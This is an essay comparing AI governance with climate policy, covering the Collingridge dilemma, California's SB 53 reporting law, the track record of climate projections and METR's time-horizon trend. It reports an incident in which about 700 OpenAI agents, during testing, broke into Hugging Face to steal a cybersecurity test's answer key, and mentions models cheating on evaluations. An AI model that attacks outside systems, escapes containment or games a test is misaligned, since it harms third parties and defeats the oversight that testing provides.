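Some harms need many users but no reorganisation of work. AI companions spread quickly, and so did cases of "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery feeds a user's delusions. Narayanan and Kapoor say both surprised most observers, while widely predicted harms, such as the manipulation of elections, had not appeared by September 2025. A review in the online law journal Jotwell says the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. A government that expects AI to change the economy slowly still has reason to act on these harms now.

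| Risk | What has to happen first | Does slow diffusion buy time? |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses across the economy | Firms reorganise work | Yes, though less in fields such as software |
| Bad decisions in hospitals or courts | Institutions let AI make or shape decisions | Yes; liability and professional rules already apply |
| Psychological harm from chatbots, deepfakes | A company releases a product and many people use it | Very little |
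| A cyberattack by one user | One person gets access to a capable model | No |
| An attack by a company's own AI agents | The company builds and tests a model | No |

The essay's critics sometimes accept the top row but dispute whether it matters most. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the real question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

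A rule that takes effect when firms adopt AI comes too late for the bottom two rows. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes governing most uses with standards, audits and liability, and keeping separate tools for extreme risks, including capability thresholds, staged release and international coordination. Only some of those tools would have helped in July. Staged release limits what customers can do with a finished model, and OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber features of its next model. Rules can prevent an accident during testing only if they apply while the company is still developing the model, so regulators have to keep up with the pace of new models even if the rest of the economy changes slowly.

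## The view that climate policy teaches early commitment

Rules that apply during a model's development have to exist before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Some people who faced a similar problem in climate policy now write about AI. They think AI's speed makes the lessons of climate policy more useful, because people working on AI will have less time to learn from their own mistakes.

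### Lessons the writers would carry over

Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance and foresight, makes this argument in *What AI governance can learn from climate* (2026). She calls climate governance the most sustained real-world experiment in managing a risk to civilisation. Institutions have had to act even though they learn the results of a decision only after damage has begun. She thinks AI policymakers are ignoring what the experiment showed about precaution and lock-in, and doing so "with a narrower window to act". Lock-in means that past investments, rules or habits make it very hard to change course.

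A reader who works on climate replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of Schwab's parallels were true but gave people in AI little to act on. Schwab answered with three proposals. First, governments should make some capability thresholds legally binding, so that whether a company may release a model depends on its test results. Second, an AI treaty should penalize countries that leave. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed out, whereas a country can leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. Third, campaigners should work through existing political channels, because climate groups needed decades to win trust and access to parliaments.

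Writers comparing AI with climate change often cite the Montreal Protocol. State of the Planet (2026), a Columbia University news site, quotes a researcher who sees it as proof that nations can agree on binding limits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the treaty succeeded because scientists agreed on the risk, industry could identify substitutes, and poorer countries received money and technology. By contrast, nobody yet sells a safe substitute for a frontier model. Even with those advantages, the treaty came 13 years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone.

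In spring 2023, in Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, software engineer Steve Newman urged people worried about AI to start building organisations at once, before they had agreed on an agenda, and to look for small early wins. His model was the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a US law that offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. Campaigners had spent decades making climate a public issue, and expert groups had detailed proposals and trusted contacts ready when Congress wanted to act. Falling prices for clean technology also helped. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, so voters in the 1970s would hardly have accepted a requirement to use them.

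The example is now somewhat less persuasive. Decades of preparation led to a large law, but in July 2025 Congress voted to end many of its tax credits early.

An essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws four lessons from climate and energy policy, only one of which is about timing. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2014 that even a small chance of climate catastrophe could justify strong policy. The essay applies his reasoning to AI and concludes that governments must start immediately, because some experts expect the danger within years.

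The other three lessons are about who gains and who loses. Developers should offer real benefits to the towns that host data centres, since local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in the United States. If AI makes enormous profits, the government should tax them and put part of the money into a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue. The government should also plan for workers before they lose their jobs to AI. It could defend most of these measures even if it thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely.

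*Notes from the other existential risk*, an August 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, recommends looking for preparations that are useful whichever forecast proves right. The campaigner says the climate movement learned this late, and for years treated adaptation (reducing the damage from changes that are not prevented) as surrender.

### Where they disagree

Newman was patient because he expected AI's disruptions over the next few years to be much like ones society had already handled, with the really serious risks coming later. That forecast looks less reliable since the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Newman also wrote that if AI progressed faster, safety work would have to speed up too, or regulation would have to slow AI down.

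But if Schwab is right that there is less time to act and Newman is right that influence takes time to build, a group founded today may become influential only after governments and companies have made the main decisions. Schwab's advice to use existing political channels could avoid this delay, because campaigners would work through groups that already have influence. It works only if those groups agree to help, and environmental groups may prefer to keep their influence for the climate.

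The writers also disagree about thresholds. Schwab wants binding ones, though she concedes that rapid development has made them hard to set. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, says the 1.5°C target gave advocates something to hold governments to. But it expresses regret that many people came to expect a sudden jump in danger at 1.5°C, which the science never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. Newman calls any such limit arbitrary, whether 2°C of warming or a trillion parameters. His one exception is the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that is.

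An arbitrary line can still make a good rule. With a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, drivers and police know what counts as a violation, even though driving at 51 is not much more dangerous. The trouble with the 1.5°C limit came mainly from how people talked about it, which is a reason to describe AI thresholds carefully but not to keep them out of law.

They also differ on crises. The essay in Resources expresses hope that policymakers will treat Anthropic's Mythos model, which could disrupt power grids and banks, as a warning shot. The campaigner expects less from warning shots, because neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced change in proportion to the problem. The campaigner argues, following the writer Roman Krznaric, that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement and ready ideas at the same time, and that AI policy lacks the movement. Later events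 partly support this. The July attack shocked people for a while, but the wider alarm came only when Coxon resigned in September.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these writers assume that people can tell early enough what to commit to. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify the effort. Once they know enough, firms, jobs and habits already depend on it. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

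A government that writes AI rules early may restrict the wrong thing. If it waits until it knows more, AI companies will have more to lose from regulation, and hospitals, banks and schools will rely on their products.

Climate policy largely escaped the first half of the dilemma. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of CO2 in any engine or furnace, so a regulator can limit the CO2 without knowing how next year's engines will work. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of warming for more than a century. Two to three decades before governments took up the issue, they had confirmed that warming could matter on a large scale.

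The remedy was also clear early on, although, as Newman's solar panels show, it was not yet affordable. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the real barriers are social, economic and political now that renewables are cheaper than fossil fuels. Climate policy faced the second half of the dilemma in full, because whole economies already ran on coal and oil when governments began to act.

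The first half of the dilemma is much harder to escape with AI, because there is no agreed quantity to cut. Some laws use the amount of computation used to train a model, but that doesn't measure what the model can do or what people will do with it. Parson listed AI among "weakly defined" technologies, in which one name covers many different activities. A rule for all of them is likely to restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and developers can often avoid it by making small changes. Shen (2026) adds that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes rapidly, works in ways that outsiders can't inspect and spreads across many sectors at once.

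Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that both problems now suffer more from a lack of political will than from a lack of technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who once thought that solving alignment would take a fundamental insight and now sees something closer to a list of known measures. If he is right, governments could require those measures today. But safeguards are less certain to work than a ban on a pollutant, because they may fail as models become more capable, whereas CO2 that nobody emits does no harm.

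For now, AI may be easier to control than greenhouse gas emissions, because a handful of companies build frontier models while climate change has billions of emitters. Parson describes a similar advantage in the early 1970s, when biologists first learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, but the researchers were few and closely connected, and most depended on public funding. They paused the work, assessed the risks and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. Private investors fund frontier AI, so governments have less leverage over it than the funding agencies had over the biologists. That leverage will probably shrink as more companies learn to build such models, which is the strongest reason for committing early.

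### Commitments that make sense under ignorance

Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate error and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. For example, a hospital that could switch to another AI supplier within a week would find it easier to drop a model that turned out to be unsafe, and it could prepare to switch without knowing what would go wrong.

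Parson proposes adopting controls early but making them easy to tighten, loosen or redirect. He would leave more of those adjustments to technical agencies, and admits that this moves some power from elected legislators to experts. The EU's carbon market shows that a policy can recover from a poor start. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes how the EU issued too many permits in 2005 and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. They could correct the mistake because the cap was a number and they had time to lower it.

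A government needs less knowledge to impose monitoring and reporting duties than to set a cap, because it can collect information before it decides what to forbid. The Institute for Law & AI argues that incident reports help close the gap between what companies and governments know, particularly while experts still disagree about good practice.

Conditional rules go further by setting in advance what will follow from a finding. A rule might say that if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, the company must restrict access to it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that prominent AI frameworks provide for revision but don't specify what information should prompt one. A conditional rule specifies that information, but someone still has to foresee the danger well enough to write the test.

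### California's reporting law and the July attack

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists a second duty, to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

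About 700 agents joined the attack, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the local news site Mission Local, though it seemed like the kind of event such a law is meant to catch. Forkast explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that result in death, injury or catastrophic harm, which leaves out a containment failure during testing. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the law or similar ones in New York and Illinois.

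The rule was supposed to get round Collingridge's first problem, but it ran into the same problem because legislators had to decide which incidents would matter. They tied the duty largely to harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Civil aviation uses a better trigger. Parson notes that the industry meticulously tracks failures that kill nobody. An AI law could likewise require a report whenever a model gets past a limit its developer has set, whether or not anyone is hurt, so that nobody would need to know beforehand which failures lead to disaster.

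A wider duty might not have informed the public any sooner. OpenAI disclosed the attack after ten days, within the fifteen days that SB 53 allows, and only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself. The public also can't obtain incident reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), these reports go to legislators and the governor, sometimes with parts blacked out. But a wider duty would have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state, even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing and OpenAI had preferred to keep quiet.

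The existing law at least gave people something specific to fix. Legislators were discussing the gap within weeks, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and state senator Scott Wiener calls that veto a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). To keep the law current, SB 53 includes a process for advising the Legislature on which developers it should cover, but legislators have to pass an amendment to change which incidents those developers must report.

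## How well past climate models predicted warming

California's legislators had to guess which AI incidents would matter. Predicting warming takes much less guesswork, because the planet's average temperature depends on a few measurable quantities. Scientists have published projections of it since 1970, so the early ones can now be compared with recorded temperatures.

### Why scientists can project warming

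A climate model is a set of equations for how the climate responds to changes such as added CO2. The equations are based on the conservation of energy, which means the heat the planet absorbs must equal the heat it sends back to space plus the heat it stores. Scientists also know fairly well how much heat added CO2 traps, because they can measure which wavelengths of heat the gas absorbs.

The extra heat that a warmer surface radiates and the heat that the deep ocean draws down from the layers above both grow roughly in proportion to the surface warming, *T*. If *λ* is the extra heat that the planet sends to space for each degree of warming, and *κ* is the heat that the deep ocean takes up for each degree, then the forcing *F* equals *λT* + *κT*. Rearranged, that gives:

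*T* = *F* / (*λ* + *κ*)

Twice the forcing therefore produces about twice the warming. *λ* is hard to estimate because it includes the effects of melting ice, extra water vapour and changing clouds, which all alter how much heat the planet keeps.

Surface temperature changes in proportion to forcing only while forcing changes slowly. A volcanic eruption can cut the forcing within months, but the surface doesn't cool in proportion, because the upper ocean needs years to respond. CO2 has built up gradually enough for the relationship to hold. *How robust is our accelerometer* (Lenssen, 2026) explains that exponential growth in CO2 should cause roughly linear warming, because each doubling adds about the same forcing.

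### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that gave both a future temperature path and the CO2 levels it was based on. They found 14 projections in eleven papers and added the main ones from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17 published between 1970 and 2001. They left a 2007 projection out of the main comparison because ten years was too short to judge it.

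"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared the warming in each of 17 projections with five temperature records, from the projection's publication to 2017 or the year it ended, whichever came first. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

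A projection can miss because its equations respond too strongly or too weakly to forcing, or because the modeller assumed the wrong forcing. Only the first is a mistake about physics. Future forcing depends on how much coal people burn and which laws they pass. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming per unit of forcing, using a measure called the implied transient climate response (TCR):

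implied TCR = *F*₂ₓ × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here *F*₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled CO2, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. Δ*T* is the change in temperature over the period, and Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human causes. They left out volcanoes and the sun because sudden jumps in forcing would distort the result. The result is the warming, in degrees, to expect at about the time CO2 has doubled, if it rises gradually. "Transient" means that the deep ocean is still warming, so the eventual warming would be greater.

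As a rough example, the 2025 figures of 1.37°C for human-induced warming and 3.10 watts for human forcing give 3.7 × 1.37 / 3.10, or about 1.6°C. The two figures have slightly different starting dates. The study used the same principle but fitted a line through many years instead of using a single ratio.

When compared by implied transient climate response (TCR), 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The implied TCR was too low in a 1971 model and too high in a 1970 projection and one of James Hansen's 1988 projections.

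Uncertain projections pass this kind of test more easily, because a wide range is more likely to include a difference of zero. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 if it matches observations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a forecast of no change. A projection that misses the observed trend by about 30% scores about 0.7. The average score was 0.69, both for temperature over time and for warming per unit of forcing.

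In the early 1970s, a forecast of "no change" in temperature was a serious alternative to the models' projections. The Earth had been cooling for a few decades, as Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's authors, points out in NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right*. By the 1990s the warming was clear, and anyone could have beaten the "no change" forecast by extending the recent trend, so good scores for the later projections are less impressive.

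Some early successes were also partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored how the ocean delays warming, which made them project too much warming for a given forcing. They left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made the forcing too low. These errors partly cancelled out. One 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature over time but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing.

Schmidt directs the NASA institute that produced several of the models, so he was partly evaluating his own institute's work. But the group published its data and code, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

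### Hansen's three scenarios

In June 1988, James Hansen, who ran the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. His testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), presented three scenarios because nobody knew how fast greenhouse gases would increase. The study behind the testimony, *Global climate changes at forecast by Goddard Institute for Space studies* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988), defined them. Emissions grew exponentially in Scenario A and at a slower, linear rate in Scenario B. In Scenario C, governments cut emissions so sharply that forcing stopped rising after 2000.

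| | Assumed forcing, compared with what happened | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Skill: temperature over time | Skill: warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Rose 97% faster | 0.33°C | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Scenario B | Rose 27% faster | 0.28°C | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Scenario C | About 40% too low | 0.16°C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Observed | – | 0.19–0.21°C | – | – |

The warming rates and the forcing figure for Scenario C come from Gavin Schmidt's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018). The other figures come from Hausfather and colleagues, who measured from 1988.

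All three scenarios were inaccurate to some degree, and people have argued ever since about which one to judge Hansen by. His paper called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three", but he described Scenario A to the senators as "business as usual". In 1998 the climate sceptic Pat Michaels showed Congress only Scenario A, the one furthest from the observations, as proof that the model had failed. Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988*, a critic's blog post, disagrees with Michaels's omission of the other two. It also quotes the paper's description of Scenario A, in which emissions grew by about 1.5% a year, compared with roughly 4% in the previous century. A senator in 1988 could reasonably have taken Scenario A for the expected course, but Michaels still gave Congress a misleading picture of the paper.

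Hansen's team estimated CO2 well in Scenarios A and B. Most of the error in forcing came from other gases, especially CFCs. The team designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and assumed CFCs would keep growing. Schmidt calculates that Scenario B's excess forcing was almost equal to the forcing from its excess CFCs.

Scenario B projected about 54% more warming after 1988 than thermometers recorded, partly because its forcing rose 27% too fast. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for the forcing it received. Wrong assumptions about gases caused slightly more than half of the error, and the model's physics caused the rest. The 21% excess is consistent with observations, given the uncertainty in both temperature and forcing, but it was probably a real flaw. Hansen's model warmed by 4.2°C for doubled CO2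 once the ocean had caught up, and Schmidt estimates that about 3.6°C would have fitted better.

Scenario C came closest on temperature, but only by accident, because the model's high sensitivity partly made up for forcing left out by assuming emissions cuts that never happened. The scenario also shows a weakness in the implied transient climate response (TCR) as a measure. Its forcing was flat after 2000 while the ocean was still catching up with earlier forcing, so dividing the temperature change by the small change in forcing gives too high a number.

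Climate scientists call such results projections rather than forecasts because they are claims about what will happen if emissions follow a given path. Scenario B was a fairly good projection but a poor forecast, partly because governments restricted CFCs.

Modellers could misuse this distinction by blaming every failed prediction on the emissions assumed. The implied TCR largely prevents this, because anyone can use it to check whether a model would have been right given the forcing that actually occurred. The 1971 model is wrong even with the actual forcing.

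### Limits of the record

Modellers can't predict future emissions from physics. Most of the old projections overestimated future CO2, and in some, its concentration rose twice as fast as it actually did. Modellers now deal with this by running several scenarios, from steep cuts to very high emissions, but a government planning sea walls still has to judge which is likely.

Regional change is harder to project than the global average because it depends on where winds and ocean currents carry heat, while the planet's energy budget constrains the average. Hansen told the senators that his model tended to produce extra warming in the southeastern and midwestern United States in the late 1980s and 1990s. In the model, the Atlantic off the US coast warmed more slowly than the land, which changed the winds and caused the extra warming. But the model held the ocean's horizontal movement of heat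 fixed at present-day values, so it could not have shown a change in currents. Hansen and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that such patterns depended on the model.

Abrupt shifts are even harder to predict. The simple equation treats *λ* and *κ* as constant, but either could change if an ice sheet or an ocean current passes a threshold. Hausfather and colleagues' comparison of the 17 projections does not test this, because it covered only global average temperature over a period of fairly steady warming.

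### The dispute over faster warming

From the 1970s, the world warmed by about 0.2°C a decade. When 2023 and 2024 became the two hottest years on record, scientists began to argue about whether warming had sped up. Part of the heat in those years was natural. Forster and colleagues estimated that the observed temperature in 2024 was 0.15°C higher than human-induced warming alone would have made it.

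Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, tried to remove natural influences by estimating how much El Niño, volcanoes and the sun had affected the temperature in each month since 1950 and subtracting those effects. After this adjustment, all five temperature records they used showed that warming had accelerated, with more than 98% confidence. The same tests on the raw data did not reach the usual 95%.

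Foster and Rahmstorf are much less certain how fast the world is warming now. If the rate changed once, the change came in 2013 or 2014, and warming has since run at 0.34 to 0.42°C a decade, depending on the record. If warming has instead been speeding up steadily since 1970, the present rate is 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade. They prefer the single change because it agrees better with trends over successive ten-year periods. But without 2023 and 2024, the last two years of their data, only two of the five records still show a significant change.

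Lenssen considers their methods generally sound but notes that nobody can remove El Niño's effect perfectly and that their tests ignore the resulting uncertainty. He also found that the average warming rate projected by climate models rises from 0.18°C a decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, though the ranges for the two periods overlap a lot. Some acceleration was therefore expected and gives no reason to think the models have failed.

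Other work in 2026 mostly supports the finding that warming has accelerated. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach*, finds acceleration with "a fair degree of certainty", but acknowledges some data snooping because earlier studies had already searched nearly the same data. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between studies to the periods they cover and the trend shapes they allow. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that Hausfather remains cautious about the new trend. Foster, commenting under Lenssen's article, wrote that he knew nobody who still believed in the old rate of slightly under 0.2°C per decade. He listed estimates from 0.24 to 0.30°C per decade, lower than his own paper's preferred range.

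The cause of the faster warming is more contentious. Forster and colleagues attribute the speed-up in human-induced warming since the 2000s mainly to falling aerosol pollution. Human forcing grew by about 0.4 watts per square metre in 2000–2009 and by about 0.6 in 2010–2019, and the faster growth was mainly due to the fall in aerosols. Foster and Rahmstorf, who did not study causes, call the aerosol explanation "likely but not settled", because measurements of aerosols and their effects are still uncertain.

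Clouds are the main complication. Satellites show that the Earth is absorbing more sunlight, partly because clouds and sea ice are reflecting less. A 2026 study by Ceppi and colleagues found that a decline in low cloud contributed. A drop in aerosols could have caused these cloud changes too, because cloud droplets form around aerosols and clouds in cleaner air are darker. But warming itself may also be thinning the clouds.

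The two explanations have different implications for future warming. Cleaning up air pollution adds warming only until the air is clean, and Forster and colleagues find that the aerosol contribution has already weakened slightly over the last three years. But if warming thins the clouds more than models assume, *λ* is smaller, and every future tonne of CO2 will cause more warming, than scientists thought.

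Measurements of the energy imbalance should help settle the matter, but they don't agree closely. Between 2001 and 2025, the imbalance grew by 0.44 watts per square metre per decade according to satellites and by 0.30 according to ocean temperatures, although the margins of error overlap. Researchers are still investigating a rapid rise in 2023 and 2024. Aerosols are the better-supported explanation for the acceleration as a whole, but that rise may have had an additional cause. The agencies that run the satellites are gradually retiring them, which could make the question harder to answer.

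### When warming reaches 1.5°C and 2°C

The dispute makes little difference to when human-induced warming reaches 1.5°C. Human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025. At 0.27°C a decade, the remaining 0.13°C takes 4.8 years from the middle of 2025, which gives early 2030.

| Warming per decade | Reaches 1.5°C | Reaches 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2°C (low end of the likely range) | 2032 | 2057 |
| 0.27°C (best estimate) | 2030 | 2048 |
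| 0.4°C (high end) | 2028 | 2041 |

Doubling the rate of warming brings forward the date of reaching 1.5°C by only a little over three years, because little warming remains before that point. Uncertainty about the present level of warming affects the date far more. If human-induced warming was 1.1°C in 2025, the bottom of its likely range, it would reach 1.5°C in about 2040 at the best-estimate rate. If it was 1.7°C, the world passed 1.5°C some years ago.

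These dates are also projections. When Lenssen described 2030 as a prediction by Foster and Rahmstorf, Foster corrected him: they had written only that the world would cross 1.5°C by then if warming continued at the pace of the last decade. That condition hardly matters for 1.5°C, since emissions would have to fall very quickly to change the rate much before 2030. It matters a great deal for 2°C, because the range of rates alone moves that date by about sixteen years, and governments have more than a decade to lower the rate.

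## How well AI progress has been predicted

AI researchers predict what next year's models will do by measuring what models can do now, looking for a trend and extending it, because they have no equivalent of climate science's energy balance to calculate from. The best-known trend is in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

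A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of the tasks. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. In the original study, the professionals earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

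AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. The curve can be written as:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

*P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half for any *β*. If *β* were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

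The time horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long a model can work, and models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

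The experts had also never seen the tasks before, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project well would probably need less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. Six years later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes, a 1,500-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings.

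METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates in January 2026. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was only 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

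Small differences between these doubling times lead to very different forecasts. The table applies each one for two years, starting from a horizon of one work week.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 11-fold | 11 weeks |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | About one working year |
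| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 100-fold | About two working years |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | About six working years |

Part of the difference comes from METR's choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which implies 21-fold growth in two years. With the new ones, it was 131 days, which implies 48-fold growth, although METR measured mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

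Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertain timings and for attempts in which the human expert failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

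The November update also tested judgment, which research needs and software can't easily score. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judgment is improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in judgment to remain hard to establish.

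A plausible reason for the uneven progress is that companies improve models by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

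Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, using tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, AI's performance on real work would lag behind the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months at the November pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that METR's trend overstates both how good AI is at real work and how quickly it is improving.

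### Forecasters' records

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'.

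A larger group made more accurate predictions over a shorter period. The website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about how AI would progress in 2025, and Epoch AI compared them with what happened. Half of the participants expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
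|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
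| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Hausfather and colleagues gave old climate projections a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The projections averaged 0.69. The five AI benchmark forecasts average about 0.8 on the same score, or about 0.7 if the starting point is the higher scores of OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time of the survey. However, the climate projections covered decades, while the AI forecasts covered a year.

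The forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. The revenue forecast scores only about 0.4. Its starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. On public concern, assuming no change would have been far more accurate than the median forecast.

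People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. The accuracy of benchmark forecasts is therefore a poor way to judge who is right about AI's long-term course. Two people can expect the same scores next year and disagree completely about how AI with those scores will affect the economy.
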